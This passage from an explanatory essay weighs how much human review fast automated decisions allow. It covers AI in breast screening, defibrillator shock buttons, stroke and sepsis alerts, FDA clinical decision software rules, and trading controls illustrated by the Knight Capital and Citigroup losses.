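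The other widely reported figure, from GEMINI, is that AI "could reduce" the time to notify "affected women" from 14 days to 3, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. The announcement doesn't define affected women, though the context suggests those with cancer, and it gives no method. The figure isn't among the results in the main paper. The live study couldn't have shortened anyone's wait, because readers saw the AI's output only after finishing routine double reading, so the figure must be a projection.

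AI can speed up care more directly by changing which patients are seen first. *How New AI Cuts Breast Cancer Screening Time for High-Risk Women* (Marks, 2026) describes a California project that uses AI to identify the women most likely to have cancer, without removing human review for anyone. These women can go from imaging to evaluation, and sometimes to a biopsy, on the same day, while women with abnormal mammograms often wait weeks.

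For most women, waiting 14 days for results instead of 3 probably causes more worry but little medical harm. The extra 11 days are 1% of the three years between British screens. A cancer that a reader misses may go undiscovered for those three years, so a programme that accepts lower accuracy to send results sooner is likely to do more harm than good.

### What a read costs, and what a recall costs

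Kelly and colleagues counted only the cost of the readers' time, and Warren and colleagues did no full cost analysis, but their data and the trials' results are enough for a rough calculation. De Vries and colleagues cite an average of 59 seconds per read, which costs about $1.48 at $90 an hour. The table applies that cost to each study and shows how much a recall would have to cost to cancel the saving. MASAI's recall figures are early results that Eisemann and colleagues cite, and the row for Warren and colleagues counts an arbitration as five reads.

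| Study | Reads saved per 1,000 women | Pay saved | Change in recalls per 1,000 | Cost per recall that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | 880 | $1,300 | +2 | $650 |
| AITIC | 1,270 | $1,880 | +7 | $270 |
| PRAIM, if nobody read tagged exams | 1,130 | $1,670 | −6 | None |
| Warren and colleagues | 800 | $1,180 | −3 | None |

AITIC saves the most reading, but its saving is also the easiest to lose. A recall can involve several scans and a biopsy, so $270 per recall doesn't seem high. If each read takes 25 seconds, as Kelly and colleagues assume, the saving would disappear at about $115 per recall.

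Even these savings are probably overstated, because AI removes the exams that are quick to read. In PRAIM, exams tagged normal made up 59% of the AI group but only about 46% of the reading time. The table also leaves out the price of the software. MASAI's saving is $1.30 per woman, so if the AI costs more than that per exam, the programme spends more than before.

The money saved on reading is therefore a weak reason to adopt AI. Better reasons are saving radiologists' time, where a programme can't hire enough of them at any price, and finding more cancers. If a recall costs $500, AITIC's seven extra recalls cost $3,500, and after subtracting the saving on reading, the programme pays about $1,600 for one more cancer found. That would be very good value unless a large share of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

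### The UK committee's reservations

The UK National Screening Committee doesn't recommend AI in the NHS breast programme. De Vries said in the university's announcement that the committee had found the evidence insufficient in quality and quantity. She argued that GEMINI adds high-quality evidence and shows that services can adapt AI to local needs. According to the announcement, though, further research is needed to quantify the benefits and any harms.

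The committee's caution still seems reasonable for any plan that removes human reads. GEMINI only simulated removing reads, while its live part added a human review. Its three-year count of interval cancers isn't available yet. Neither NHS–Google study changed patients' care. MASAI did, and it is the strongest evidence against the committee's caution, but it counted interval cancers over about two years. British women wait three years between screens, so a missed cancer has longer to grow.

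The case against using AI as an extra check is weaker, since it helped GEMINI's readers find 11 more cancers, though it also led to 44 recalls that turned out to be unnecessary. A larger British trial, EDITH, will compare different AI tools at 30 sites, according to HospiMedica's *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload*. Its full count of interval cancers won't be available until at least three years after the last woman is screened.

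## How much delay can urgent medical care bear?

Waiting longer for a screening result usually does little medical harm, but a patient in cardiac arrest gets worse within seconds. Doctors have minutes to treat a blocked artery in the brain and usually have hours to treat a spreading infection. How much a human reviewer can usefully do in that time depends on the length of the delay and on whether the reviewer can judge the machine's proposal at all.

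### Seconds: the shock button

In ventricular fibrillation, the most treatable kind of cardiac arrest, the heart quivers instead of pumping, and an electric shock can stop the quivering. Many public places keep an automated external defibrillator (AED) for passers-by to use. Its software is much older and simpler than a modern AI model, but it determines by itself whether a shock is needed, using the heart rhythm it reads through two pads on the chest. If one is, a semi-automatic AED tells the rescuer to press a button, which is approval before action. A fully automatic AED gives a warning and then delivers the shock itself.

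*Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination* (2024), based on 3,723 patients in an Amsterdam registry, links each extra minute between the emergency call and the first shock to a 6% lower probability of leaving hospital alive. The reduction is in relative terms, so a 40% chance would fall to 37.6%. At this rate, a ten-second delay would lower a patient's chance of survival by about 1%, also in relative terms. Later shocks also worked less often, ending the fibrillation in 93% of patients when the shock came within 6 minutes and 75% when it took more than 16.

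A person can press a shock button in well under ten seconds. In *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons* (2005), Beckers, Fries and colleagues had 236 new medical students use a training AED on a manikin. Students with the semi-automatic model, who had to press the button themselves, delivered a shock after 77.5 seconds on average, and those with the fully automatic model after 85.2. A week later, after a 15-minute lecture, the times were 55 and 59.6 seconds. The automatic model was programmed to wait three seconds longer before the shock, which explains only part of the gap. Beckers and colleagues suspected that the software version mattered and that different voice prompts might change the result.

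An older study of ambulance crews, *In-Field Comparison between Fully Automatic and Semi-Automatic Defibrillators*, found the opposite. Crews with fully automatic machines delivered a shock 16.6 seconds after attaching the leads, compared with 44.3 seconds for crews in neighbouring communities with semi-automatic ones. Survival was 26% with the fully automatic machines and zero with the semi-automatic ones, but 28 seconds can't explain a difference that large if each minute of delay lowers survival by 6%. The communities probably differed in other ways, or chance played a part.

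The larger problem is that some rescuers never press the shock button. *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues, 2017) examined recordings from real arrests in which AEDs advised a shock 1,091 times. No shock followed in 59 cases, or 5%. The operator failed to deliver the shock in 33 of these, pressed the "off" button in eight, and somebody removed the AED in 17. A fully automatic model would presumably have delivered most of the 33 shocks. It might not have helped with the eight, since three of the students with the automatic model switched it off while looking for a shock button.

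As a rough comparison, the automatic model lowers every patient's chance of survival by about 0.8% if it really is 7.7 seconds slower. If bystanders fail to press the button after 3% of shock advices, the average chance falls by about 0.35% when the next shock comes two minutes later, and by 1.2% when it comes eight minutes later. The automatic model's advantage therefore isn't certain, but its delay comes from its programming and prompts, which a manufacturer can change more easily than a frightened bystander's behaviour.

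The button would still be worth having if rescuers used it to stop wrong shocks. The AEDs in Zijlstra's study wrongly advised a shock 44 times, or 4% of the time, but untrained rescuers can't read a heart rhythm, so they must catch almost none of these errors. If they catch none, the break-even formula never favours a check, however often the machine is wrong. The errors were also less serious than they sound, because only two of the shocks that followed them changed the heart's rhythm.

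A rescuer, unlike a defibrillator, can see whether anyone is touching the patient. Hosmans, Maquoi and colleagues (2008), in *Safety of fully automatic external defibrillation by untrained lay rescuers*, tested this with a manikin and a bystander who held its arm. Rescuer and bystander were both clear at the moment of the shock in 34% of cases with the fully automatic model, but in only 18% with the semi-automatic one, which requires the rescuer to press a button. Both rates are poor, and giving the rescuer control of the shock did not improve safety. Hosmans and colleagues suggest that the automatic model's extra instructions helped, and that rescuers with a button to press paid less attention to the bystander.

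Evidence from real cardiac arrests is limited. *Retrospective analysis of shock decision and delivery*, from 2019, covers 41 arrests in which rescuers used a fully automatic AED. All 26 patients who needed a shock got one immediately, and the software delivered one inappropriate shock in 236 rhythm analyses. But if 5% of patients had missed their shock, as happens when a rescuer must press a button, 26 successes in a row would still occur about a quarter of the time. The device also warned of movement in 16 of the arrests, and in four of those the patient was regaining consciousness. A person would have noticed that at once, so a rescuer is still useful for watching the patient and intervening if needed.

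Even professionals may save time by letting the defibrillator interpret the heart rhythm. *A comparison of biphasic manual and semi-automatic external defibrillation* (2023) found only two studies that compared semi-automatic use with manual use, in which the operator interprets the rhythm. In one of them, the mean time to first shock was more than 10% shorter with semi-automatic use.

### Minutes: insulin doses that nobody approves

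Automated insulin delivery combines a glucose sensor, a pump and software that adjusts the dose for people with diabetes. A typical sensor takes a reading about every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If the user had to spend 20 seconds approving each adjustment, approvals would take more than an hour and a half a day and make unbroken sleep impossible.

The user and the clinic therefore control the insulin pump in advance, by setting a glucose target and dose limits for its software to work within. If the sensor loses contact, a sensible fallback is a background rate that the clinic has already chosen. Stopping the pump for long would be a poor fallback, because people with type 1 diabetes need some insulin all the time.

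In many automated insulin delivery systems, the user still enters how much carbohydrate they are about to eat. The user is supplying a fact that the sensor can't detect yet, not reviewing the machine's decision. This matters because injected insulin acts more slowly than sugar from a meal, so software that waits for glucose to rise gives insulin late.

A user who forgets to announce lunch will probably have high glucose for a few hours, but a single episode rarely does lasting harm. Announcing a meal and then not eating it is more dangerous, because the extra insulin can push glucose low enough to cause confusion or unconsciousness. Announcing meals therefore helps the system respond faster but also allows user errors. Limiting the dose gives some protection against both these errors and the software's.

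### Minutes: alerts for stroke

In a large-vessel occlusion, a clot blocks one of the main arteries that supply the brain. The standard treatment is thrombectomy, in which a doctor passes a device through an artery to remove the clot. Hospitals aim to do this within 90 minutes of the patient's arrival.

Without AI, the scan waits for a radiologist, who tells the stroke specialist, who calls in the team. Software such as Viz.ai's checks the scan as soon as it is available and alerts the whole team by smartphone if it detects a possible blockage. This removes waiting from the consultation process, but the doctors still look at the images and decide whether to operate.

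*Artificial intelligence in transitional care* summarises a 2023 study by Field and colleagues that compared 262 thrombectomy patients treated before and after a hospital network adopted the software. The time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 15 minutes at the main stroke centre, a sixth of the 90-minute target. Transfers from outlying hospitals became 37 minutes faster, probably because news has to pass through more people when two hospitals are involved.

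*The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also reports faster treatment, among 222 patients at a centre in a mostly Hispanic urban area. One of the paper's authors works for Viz.ai. The centre introduced the software in July 2020, when the pandemic was changing how hospitals worked, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the alerts. A better method is to randomise which groups of patients get the software and when. Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023) did this for thrombectomy times in a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole groups, such as hospitals, instead of individual patients.

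Getting patients to the procedure 15 minutes sooner matters only if it leaves them less disabled, and the time saved isn't proof that it does. It probably helps, though, because brain tissue keeps dying while the artery is blocked.

### Moving one patient forward

Software can also save time by changing the order in which a radiologist reads scans. This differs from a phone alert because the radiologist can read only one scan at a time, so moving one patient forward makes others wait longer.

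Suppose a radiologist reads scans at the pace of the reviewer in the earlier example, with three minutes per scan on average and 16 arriving an hour. A scan waits an average of 12 minutes before anyone reads it. Now suppose software flags some scans, and the radiologist always takes flagged ones next, without interrupting a reading already under way. If flagged scans take no longer to read than the rest, the standard formula for such a queue gives these waits:

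| Share of scans flagged | Wait for a flagged scan | Wait for any other scan |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12 minutes |
| 5% | 2.5 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| 50% | 4 minutes | 20 minutes |

The average wait stays at 12 minutes in every row because the radiologist does the same amount of work. If the software flags one scan in 20, those patients each wait 9.5 minutes less and the others wait half a minute longer. That is an excellent trade-off if most of the flagged patients have had a stroke. If it flags half the scans, each flagged patient benefits less and everyone else waits eight minutes longer.

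Any stroke patients the software misses are left at the back of the queue. With 5% of scans flagged, they wait half a minute longer than before, and a radiologist still reads their scans. Reordering is therefore fairly safe, provided that staff don't come to treat an unflagged scan as a normal one. If the software breaks down, the radiologist reads scans in order of arrival, as before.

Software that reorders the list can shorten a stroke patient's wait for a human decision, but if software prepares a treatment order that needs a doctor's signature, the patient must still wait for it.

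### Hours: alerts for sepsis

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors try to give antibiotics early, often within an hour, but the first signs can look like many other illnesses. Hospitals therefore use software that monitors patients' records and alerts staff to possible sepsis. A clinician then examines the patient and either rejects the alert or confirms it and orders treatment.

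The best-known example is TREWS, a sepsis alert system developed at Johns Hopkins. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, it generated 31,591 alerts from 469,419 encounters at five hospitals. Clinicians recorded an evaluation of 53% of the alerts within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

That 38% is a good reason to keep the clinician. If the software ordered antibiotics by itself, more than half of the orders would go to patients whose sepsis a clinician would not have confirmed. A clinician can examine the patient and order tests, and so presumably catches a far larger share of errors than a bystander using an AED. Harm develops over hours, so a few minutes at the bedside do little damage, and the harmful delay is the time before anyone opens the alert.

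Adams and colleagues published the main study of TREWS in 2022. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review from August 2026, reports that the study included 6,877 patients with sepsis. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%.

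Clinicians were not randomly assigned to respond quickly or slowly, so the result does not establish that quick confirmation saved those lives. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, takes the result as evidence that an alert "can meaningfully impact patients' outcomes", but all the patients in the comparison had an alert, so it cannot show the effect of having one.

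An invented example shows how the same gap could arise even if prompt confirmation saved no lives. Suppose that 12% of sepsis patients die on well-staffed wards and 20% on overstretched ones, however quickly staff confirm alerts. Suppose also that well-staffed wards confirm 80% of alerts promptly and overstretched wards 40%. With 100 patients on each kind of ward, 120 get a prompt confirmation and 14.7% of them die. Of the other 80, 18% die. Staffing accounts for the entire difference of 3.3 percentage points.

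Adjustment removes a difference like this only if the researchers have recorded its cause. Recognisability could have a similar effect, because patients with vague symptoms get a later confirmation than those with a fever and an obvious infection, and may be harder to treat anyway. Timing can also distort the comparison, because a patient who dies before anyone opens the alert can't be in the prompt group. But clinicians may hurry most for the sickest patients, which would hide some of any real benefit. The August 2026 review therefore calls the association clinically relevant but warns that confounding may remain.

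*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review from 2025, describes a randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand. With machine-learning alerts, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. That is one more patient treated within the hour for every 12 with sepsis. The trial shows that alerts can speed up treatment, but not how many lives this saves. Only three of the 11 studies in the review measured any real-world outcome.

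An alert can also arrive too late to save time. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, discusses a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records. The model relied partly on signs that a doctor was already worried. Its success in identifying high-risk patients fell from a reported 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

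In an independent test on 38,455 hospitalisations, the Epic model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Staff would have to check about eight alerts to find one true case, compared with between two and three for TREWS. If each check took five minutes, finding one case would take 42 minutes of staff time with the Epic model and 13 with TREWS. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, which the commentary attributes to alert fatigue and workload as well as to the model. The commentary credits much of TREWS's better record to the nurses and doctors who helped design it. That explanation is plausible, but the commentary also treats the mortality result as proven.

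### When a doctor has no time to check

Under American law, whether software needs regulating depends partly on whether the doctor has time to think. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 says that software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace, it must work from ordinary medical information, it must make recommendations to a health professional, and it must let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

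The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can't meet the fourth criterion for exemption from device regulation, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations. Software that fails a criterion remains a device under FDA oversight, which can include a review before it goes on sale.

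The FDA's examples cover most of the cases above. The FDA classes an alarm that analyses patient records for signs of stroke or sepsis as a device, along with software that uses a radiologist's report to indicate whether a stroke patient should go to a major centre. Software that analyses the scan itself fails the first criterion, however much time the doctor has. A calculator that tells a diabetic patient how much insulin to take with a meal fails both because a patient uses it and because the decision is time-critical.

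In January 2026 the FDA revised this guidance, a change its commissioner presented as cutting unnecessary regulation. In the main relaxation, the FDA says it won't enforce the device rules on software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This can cover software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from blood pressure, smoking and a few other facts, but not if the software predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

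FDA's revised guidance on clinical decision support software changed very little for urgent decisions. The 2022 version excluded time-critical software under the third criterion, which requires software to support a professional's judgment and not replace it. The revision removed most of the language about that exclusion from the third criterion. FDA's webinar on the 2022 version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), shows that the exclusion already applied under both the third and fourth criteria, although Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes it as newly added to the fourth. National Law Review notes that the new text still ties urgency to the third criterion in at least one place, perhaps by oversight. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) concludes that the change makes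 no practical difference, since such software was a regulated device before and remains one.

The FDA is right that a doctor with two minutes can't assess how an algorithm reached its answer. It trusts doctors more when they have time, requiring only that they be able to review the basis of a recommendation. But in the coding experiment described earlier, reviewers missed most of the hidden defects even though nobody was waiting on them.

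The guidance also doesn't define "time-critical", as Covington notes. The FDA's examples go well beyond emergencies and include software that uses daily readings to predict when a heart-failure patient will need hospital care. A tool that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant does not count as time-critical. Gonzalez and Newberger say it is unclear what time frame a prediction needs to avoid review, so a company whose software predicts heart attacks over the next month can't be sure whether it needs review.

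## How can people oversee trading that is faster than they are?

A doctor with two minutes can at least look at a scan before the hospital acts on it. In electronic markets, one firm's program can send an order and a rival's can respond before a person could see either. People control the fastest trading by making decisions beforehand and stopping it when it goes wrong.

### Races that last microseconds

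When the price of a share rises on one exchange, offers to sell at the old price remain on other exchanges for an instant. The first program to reach them can buy the share for less than it is now worth, so the firms that made the offers race to cancel them. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured such races using nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in autumn 2015. The messages include failed attempts to trade or cancel, which ordinary market data leave out, so they show the losers of each race as well as the winner.

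In the most common kind of race, the winner beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Even with nothing to read, a person needs about a fifth of a second to press a button after a light comes on, which is 20,000 to 40,000 times as long. The broadest definition of a race that Aquilina and colleagues tried still allowed only 3 milliseconds. The data are 11 years old, but the gap between human and trading speeds is unlikely to have narrowed, since by 2021 firms were measuring their speed in microseconds and even nanoseconds.

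Having a person approve each order would cost too much even if there were time to do it. The average race was worth about £2 (about $3 at the time), while a three-minute review at $90 an hour costs $4.50. Each stock in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had an average of 537 races a day, so reviewing one order from every race across the index would take about 2,700 hours a day. A single mistake in a trade this small hardly matters, but a program can repeat it millions of times, so the useful checks are on the program and its total trading.

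### Trades that can wait for approval

A pension fund that moves 2% of its money from shares to bonds can usually wait a day for a committee. A private investor whose AI agent proposes a purchase can usually wait too, though the price may move. Suppose the agent proposes buying $10,000 of a share whose price typically moves 1.5% over a 390-minute trading day. Random price movements grow with the square root of time, so the typical move during a ten-minute wait is 1.5% × √(10/390), or 0.24%, which is $24 on this purchase. For a two-hour wait, it is $83.

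But the price is about as likely to fall as to rise, so over many purchases the average loss from waiting is close to zero. Waiting costs money on average only if the price tends to move against the order, for instance because other traders are acting on the same news. If the news raises the price steadily by 1% over half an hour, a ten-minute wait loses $33.

Suppose the investor catches 90% of mistaken orders, each of which would lose $1,000, never rejects a good one, and values the time for each review at $1. By the break-even formula, requiring approval is worthwhile if more than 0.11% of orders are mistaken. If waiting for approval also loses $33 per order, the threshold rises to 3.8%. The investor can also approve a maximum price, so that the order fails if the price rises above it. Failing is safe if the purchase is optional, but a minimum price on a sale could leave someone without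 cash they need that day.

Large investors often combine human approval with automation. A person decides on a *parent order*, such as selling $58 million of shares during the day, and a program splits it into many small *child orders* and times each one. The person can check the parent order but not the child orders.

Fast trading may still be subject to the rules for algorithmic trading even if a human approves it. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) interprets "algorithmic trading" broadly, so that it can include any trading in which an algorithm determines more than where to send an order or how to process it afterwards.

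### Controls before, during and after trading

The main EU rules on these controls, known as RTS 6, are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016). A firm must test a trading algorithm away from the live market, and someone designated by senior management must authorise its release and any substantial update. Before release, the firm must set limits on the number of products the algorithm may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it may build up, and the number of markets it may use. An algorithm that only recommends trades is exempt from the testing rules if people carry out those trades by non-automated means.

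The next control is a set of hard limits that software applies to each order before it leaves the firm. RTS 6 requires limits on price, value, volume and the number of messages. It also requires a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions and keeps it off until a designated staff member turns it back on.

The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, has similar aims. According to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, brokers must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look erroneous because of their price, size or duplication. Brokers must also review these controls regularly, and their chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

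A hard limit can be as simple as the example in *Nine Challenges in Modern Algorithmic Trading and Controls* (2021), two lines of code that reject an order if its value exceeds a stored number. Going by Besanson's range for simple checks, the delay is roughly between microseconds and a few milliseconds. Ten extra microseconds could lose a typical race, but that race is worth only about £2. Since the rules require every firm to run such checks, a firm is at a disadvantage only if its checks are slower than its rivals'. RTS 6 sets no maximum time for these checks.

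During trading, both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor the algorithm, and their systems must produce alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. *Article 12 General monitoring obligations*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, also requires exchanges and other trading venues to monitor trading, with the same five-second limit, and to limit the flow of orders.

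RTS 6 requires a firm to have a *kill switch* that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders if something goes wrong. The switch can't undo completed trades, so the firm still owns whatever it has bought. An exchange can also pause trading for everyone.

After it trades, the firm compares its records with those of exchanges and brokers. It must do this in real time if the exchanges and brokers supply real-time data, because a mismatch may be the first sign that a program is still making mistakes. Checks for market manipulation can take until the next trading day.

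### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC traced the loss to an update of Knight's order-routing software. A technician had copied the new code to only seven of Knight's eight servers. The eighth still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. Knight had also moved the code that detected when an order was complete, without retesting Power Peg.

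When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were complete but didn't send that information to the server. The server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of others by mistake.

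Staff could have caught the fault before it cost anything. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails that named the order software and the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

At 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But their monitoring screen didn't display the limit, and nothing linked the limit to the software that sent orders. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so technical staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then malfunctioned in the same way as the eighth.

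The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the incident. An hour of a second technician's time, at $90, would have cost less than Knight lost in a thousandth of a second. Months earlier, Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certificate without noticing that it mistakenly stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls did comply. Such a signature makes someone answerable for the controls but doesn't show that anyone has checked them.

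### What each minute of delay costs

If a faulty program loses money at a steady rate, then

loss before a stop = loss rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so a five-minute response would have cost about $50 million. The five seconds that RTS 6 allows for an alert would have cost about $850,000. Knight lost nothing during the 89 minutes between the first emails and the opening of the market.

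The average is only a rough guide to the first few minutes. A quick stop might have cost less than the formula gives, because the failed repair made the problem worse and large positions are harder to sell than small ones.

A firm can also use the formula to find out how fast its people must be. If Knight could have accepted a loss of $1 million, people had about six seconds to notice, decide and stop. Nobody can reliably do that, so a limit on exposure has to do the work:

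maximum loss = position limit × share of the position's value lost

Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute. At that rate, the account would have reached its $2 million limit in under a second. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the positions' value. If the limit had automatically blocked further orders, the same percentage loss would have been about $140,000. With an automatic block, the loss depends on how low people set the limit and whether it works, rather than on how quickly they respond.

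### Citigroup's mistaken basket

The error at Citigroup's London trading business on 2 May 2022 was in the parent order, rather than in the child orders as at Knight. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units, which created a basket worth $444 billion.

The trader did check the order. Because a data feed was down, the software had set the price of the index at −1, so the trader saw −58 million, the number they expected. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, 18 at a time. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, 65 of these were for hard limits, which no trader could override. The trader overrode the rest without scrolling through the list, which would have taken 40 screens,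 and then clicked "OK" on a final box showing the remaining total of about $196 billion.

| What happened to the basket | Value |
|---|---|
| Hard limits blocked it before the final box | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected it on arrival | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended it during trading | $163 billion |
| The program sold it | $1.4 billion |
| It was still open when the trader cancelled | $24.6 billion |

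Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket, but the sales that got through coincided with a drop of just over 4% in a broad index of European shares within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators then fined it a total of £61.6 million, which was more than the loss.

Citigroup's selling began at 8:56:40. The trader noticed a problem at 9:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30. Noticing took three-quarters of that time, and Citigroup lost an average of about $3.5 million a minute. Knight's senior staff noticed their problem at once but spent nearly all of their 45 minutes working out what to stop. Faster alerts would therefore have done little for Knight, and a better kill switch could have saved Citigroup only the last three and a half minutes.

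Citigroup's trading system produced 284 alerts in the first six seconds, each for an unusually large order. The team that normally watched for these alerts was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't react. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, and followed up four hours later.

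Having two people monitor trading throughout an 8.5-hour day costs about $380,000 a year at $90 an hour each. They would pay for themselves if they prevented one $48 million loss in a century, but Citigroup had two teams responsible for monitoring that morning and neither prevented the loss.

Citigroup's New York desk had put a hard limit on the total value of a basket in 2013, and the FCA found that the same kind of limit in London would have cancelled the whole order. Citigroup added one in London 11 days after the incident, but set it at $4 billion, 69 times what the trader meant to sell. Citigroup lost about 3.4% of the value of the shares it sold, and at that rate a mistaken $4 billion basket would lose about $137 million if nobody stopped it. The limit caps the damage from very large mistakes, but people still have to catch mistakes below it. The program makes that easier by spreading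 its sales over the day.

### A five-second pause in 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, an event known as the flash crash. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises the official findings. Between 2:32 and 2:45 that afternoon, a fund manager's program sold about 35,000 E-Minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. Large net sellers sold about 80,000 contracts in that time, while large net buyers bought only about 50,000.

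At 2:45:28, an automatic control at the exchange, CME, stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised after trading resumed, according to the official report, quoted in Drum (2010). CME Group (2010) says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, and SEC slides (2010) also date the rebound from the pause.

The five-second pause probably worked more by interrupting a spiral of automated selling than by giving people time to think. Five seconds is hardly enough for a person to work out why a market is falling, but it is at least 500,000 times the usual winning margin in the London races, so trading programs had plenty of time to send new offers to buy.

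This is only one event, and CME had an interest in crediting its own control. Prices might have turned at that moment anyway. Still, the timing is striking, because the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51 while prices rose. The pause also covered only one product, and buyers of individual shares also became scarce at about the same time. Some shares traded for as little as a penny, because some firms had left offers in the market at prices they didn't expect anyone to accept. CME called for an end to such offers and for uniform rules on cancelling clearly mistaken trades, which would make some errors reversible.

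### Stopping trades that were sound

Limits also stop good orders. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, as the pandemic made prices swing, staff raised the limit from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed it again until after the 2022 incident. The FCA found that a 5% limit would have reduced the amount sold.

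A hypothetical example shows why staff raised the limit. Suppose a bank trades 349 stocks, as many as were in the mistaken basket, and their daily price changes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5% in calm markets and 5% in a crisis.

| Limit | Shares beyond it by the end of a calm day | Shares beyond it by the end of a crisis day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 111 |
| 15% | Almost none | 1 |

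In a crisis, the 5% limit would needlessly hold up nearly a third of the bank's trading. In a calm market, the 15% limit would do almost nothing until a mistaken order had moved a price by 15%. A limit that rose and fell with recent price swings would avoid both problems. RTS 6 already requires firms to adjust their market and credit risk limits as prices and trading conditions change.

Most false stops cost far less than a disaster. Suppose a false alarm had delayed the intended $58 million sale by ten minutes. If the market typically moves 1% over an 8.5-hour day, the delay would typically have changed the sale's value by about $81,000, up or down. Even if every such delay went against the bank, it would take about 590 of them to match the $48 million loss.

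The cost can be much higher if a limit stops two linked trades and staff resend only one. In May 2018, the PRA reports, a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the day's closing price, to move them from another bank. Both orders broke the exchange's limit of €20 million per order, so the exchange rejected them. Citigroup's staff saw only the rejected purchase. They split it in two and managed to send one part before the closing auction ended. With no matching sale, the purchase pushed the price up, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The order was genuine and the limit worked as intended, but the monitoring software didn't show staff that the two trades belonged together.

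*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that a person monitoring a system needs a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones. Citigroup's list of 711 warnings did this badly because it mixed trivial excesses with enormous ones.

RTS 6 lets a firm release a sound order that a limit has blocked, but only for that specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk team must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. Requiring human approval before these few orders go through is safer than letting traders dismiss their own warnings, though it is too slow for a trade that has to happen before the close.

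### Is human oversight of fast trading an illusion?

*Illusion of Control*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, argues that human oversight of fast, AI-driven markets is "often illusory". Citing Knight and the flash crash, it says people are too slow to step in during high-frequency trading. It proposes limits that people approve in advance, automatic circuit breakers, and AI agents that monitor themselves and pass only ambiguous cases to a person.

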